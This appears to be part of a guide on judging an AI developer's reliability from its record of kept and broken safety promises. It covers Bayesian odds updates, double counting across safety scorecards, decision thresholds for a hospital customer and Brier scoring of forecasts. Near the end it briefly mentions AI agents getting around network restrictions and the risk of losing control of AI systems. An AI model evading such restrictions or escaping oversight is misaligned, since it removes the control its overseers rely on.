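Before reading the developer's record, the assessor puts the odds that it is reliable at 3 to 1, based on comparable companies. The record contains seven cases in which keeping a promise required a sacrifice. The developer kept its promise in six of them, including two in which it delayed a launch. In the seventh, it released a model before an outside tester had finished the promised checks. The developer doesn't dispute this. It told its customers within four days, and has since changed its release process so that no model can go out without the tester's approval. The assessor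 leaves out about 20 promises that any developer would have kept, and any for which there is no evidence of whether the developer kept them.

| Evidence | Effect on the odds | Odds that it is reliable | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Six kept costly tests | × 1.2 six times, or × 2.99 | 8.96 to 1 | 90% |
| One clear breach | ÷ 6 | 1.49 to 1 | 60% |
| Prompt disclosure and repair | × 1.5 | 2.24 to 1 | 69% |

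The 1.2 and the 6 have to be consistent because they describe the same two kinds of developer. They are consistent if reliable developers break about 3% of their costly promises and opportunistic ones break about 19%. Someone who thinks that a breach is very strong evidence against a developer, but that kept promises are almost no evidence in its favor, must believe that even opportunistic developers rarely break costly promises.

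Those rates also let us use the judgment of character to forecast whether the developer will break its next costly promise. There is a 69% chance that the developer is the kind that breaks 3% of such promises, and a 31% chance that it is the kind that breaks 19%. The chance that it will break the next one is therefore about 8%, up from about 5% before the breach.

The next table changes one input at a time.

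| Change | Probability that it is reliable |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 1 | 43% |
| Starting odds of 9 to 1 | 87% |
| The six kept promises turn out to have been easy (× 1 each) | 43% |
| The breach may have been a misreading (÷ 3) | 82% |
| The breach is much less likely from a reliable developer (÷ 15) | 47% |
| The developer concealed the breach (÷ 3 in place of × 1.5) | 33% |

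The starting odds matter more than any other assumption. Two assessors who agree on every fact about this developer could, in good faith, end up at 43% and 87%. More argument about the breach wouldn't bring them together, so they should compare their reference classes instead. Their forecasts are closer than their opinions of the company. The first puts the chance that it breaks its next costly promise at 12% and the second at 5%, because even an opportunistic developer keeps about four in five such promises.

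Concealment would hurt the developer's assessment more than any other fact the assessor might still discover. It would lower the probability that the developer is reliable to 33% and raise the chance of another breach to about 14%. An assessor with time to check only one thing should find out when the developer's managers learned about the early release. Whether the developer made a real sacrifice to keep the six promises it kept is nearly as important, and may be easier to find out.

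### Counting the same evidence twice

The assessor can multiply these factors only if each one measures how much more likely a fact is from a reliable developer than from an opportunistic one, given the facts already counted. If nearly every developer that discloses a breach also repairs it, the repair adds almost no evidence beyond the disclosure. An assessor who gave each a factor of 1.5 would get 77% instead of 69%.

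The six kept promises raise the same problem. If a single decision to delay one model happened to fulfill three of them, those three should count as one test. That leaves four tests in all and lowers the estimate to 61%.

The starting odds are the easiest place to double count without noticing. If the assessor took them from a published grade set by people who already knew about the breach, the breach would count twice. Dividing the odds by 6 again would lower the estimate from 69% to 27%. The assessor should therefore not take the starting odds from a scorecard that covers the same period as the developer's record.

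The existing scorecards overlap, which is hard to see from their totals. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence SaferAI collected for its safety frameworks domain, although its own reviewers do the grading. Averaging the two organizations' scores would count much of the same evidence twice. Signing a voluntary commitment can also help a company in two of the institute's domains. Signing counts as an indicator under information sharing, and reviewers gave some companies without a framework a little credit for it under safety frameworks.

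The index lists one disputed event under two indicators in the same domain, once as a major incident and once under military use of AI. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic's Claude may have been involved in choosing the target of a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the US military is still investigating, according to the index. Because the indicators have no fixed weights, readers can't tell whether a reviewer counted the event once or twice.

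Listing the decisions and causes behind the evidence, and attaching each fact to one of them, helps avoid double counting. News coverage, lawsuits and critical reports about the same breach go on the same line, and change the estimate only if they reveal something new. Two breaches of the same rule may also look like one problem, but if they happened a year apart and different managers approved them, they are probably two decisions.

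### When to act on a small probability

An estimate of 69% doesn't determine whether the hospital should keep its supplier. That depends on what a broken promise would cost and what it would cost to avoid the risk. If switching suppliers would remove the risk entirely, it is worth doing when

chance of a breach > cost of switching / expected loss from a breach

Suppose that switching costs $200,000.

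| Expected loss from a breach | Switch if the chance of a breach exceeds | Decision at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | Stay |
| $2 million | 10% | Stay |
| $5 million | 4% | Switch |

At $5 million, the hospital should switch even though its supplier is probably reliable. It should also switch under the 5% forecast of the assessor who started at 9 to 1, so the two assessors don't need to settle their disagreement. At $1 million, it shouldn't switch under either forecast. The choice of starting odds would change the decision only at $2 million.

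The hospital can also have its own staff do an extra check, which is cheaper than switching. If the check costs $20,000 and would halve the $1 million loss from a breach, it is worth adding when the chance of a breach exceeds 4%. At 8%, the hospital should keep the supplier and add the check.

A hospital can make either choice without judging the developer's character. If it switches at 8%, it still believes the supplier is probably reliable, so it shouldn't later treat its own decision as evidence that the company was dishonest. Waiting to be certain can also be dangerous, as it was at Davis-Besse, where the regulator thought it needed proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown.

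For the largest harms, the risk threshold can be far lower than any track record could establish. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the institute's reviewers, has asked AI companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems is no more than one in a hundred million, according to The Independent. Russell compares this with the standard for nuclear reactors. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take about 300 million years of operation without a loss of control. A company would have to rely on an argument about how its systems work, and even an excellent record of kept promises would be only a small part of that argument.

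If the imagined harm is large enough, this reasoning can justify almost any precaution, however weak the evidence that the harm could happen. This problem has no clean solution, but an assessor can at least ask for some evidence of the mechanism, such as test results or near misses, and start with precautions that would be worthwhile even if the probability were several times lower. The assessor should also count any delayed benefits against a precaution.

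Governments can act on a shared risk without judging any one company. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would go further and let a new regulator block dangerous models. The auditor requirement applies to developers whatever their records, which makes sense if the danger comes mainly from what the models can do. A developer's record could still affect how closely an auditor looks.

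### Recording forecasts and scoring them

A forecast of 8% is easier to check than a grade of C+, which no event could show to be wrong, and checking is easier still after many similar forecasts. To make this possible, the assessor should record the exact question, the date, the probability, and who will settle the question if the developer disputes the outcome. The record should also include the starting odds and the factor for each piece of evidence, so that the assessor can later see which of them was wrong. When the estimate changes, the assessor should add a new entry and leave the old one as it was.

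The Brier score measures how close such forecasts came. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. These forecasts about the invented developer cover one year.

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
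|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks its next costly promise | 8% | No | 0.006 |
| It publishes a safety report late | 25% | Yes | 0.563 |
| It withdraws a promise before it applies | 30% | No | 0.090 |
| It announces an incident that it found itself | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |

The average is 0.20. Somebody who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so the assessor did slightly better. A harder test is to beat someone who always gives the average rate for comparable developers. If the assessor can't do that, studying this developer's record didn't improve the answers.

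The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability p and the assessor forecasts f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The assessor can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p. If the true chance is 8%, forecasting 8% gives an expected score of 0.074, while forecasting 20% to sound tough on the company gives 0.088.

That is a small difference, and luck can easily hide it. If both assessors made 20 independent forecasts of this kind, the one who said 20% would still come out ahead about one time in five. Few developers face 20 costly tests, so it makes sense to pool forecasts across developers and kinds of question. The forecasts also have to be reasonably independent. When a supplier such as Irregular leaves several developers' test networks open, many forecasts can be wrong for the same reason.

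The score is also a poor guide to forecasts of rare disasters. An assessor who says 0% when the true chance is 1% scores only 0.0001 worse on average than one who says 1%, although that 1% could be the whole reason to act. A logarithmic score at least discourages false certainty, because it gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at 0% happens. But nobody can learn much about a one-in-a-million forecast by waiting for the outcome. It is more useful to forecast more common events that precede a disaster, such as whether agents will get around a network restriction in the next six months.

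An easy practice question is whether OpenAI's overall score will fall below 2.0 in the next edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. The score would have to drop by more than 0.28, and none of the top three companies' scores moved by more than 0.07 last time. However, the reviewers hadn't seen the events of July at that point.
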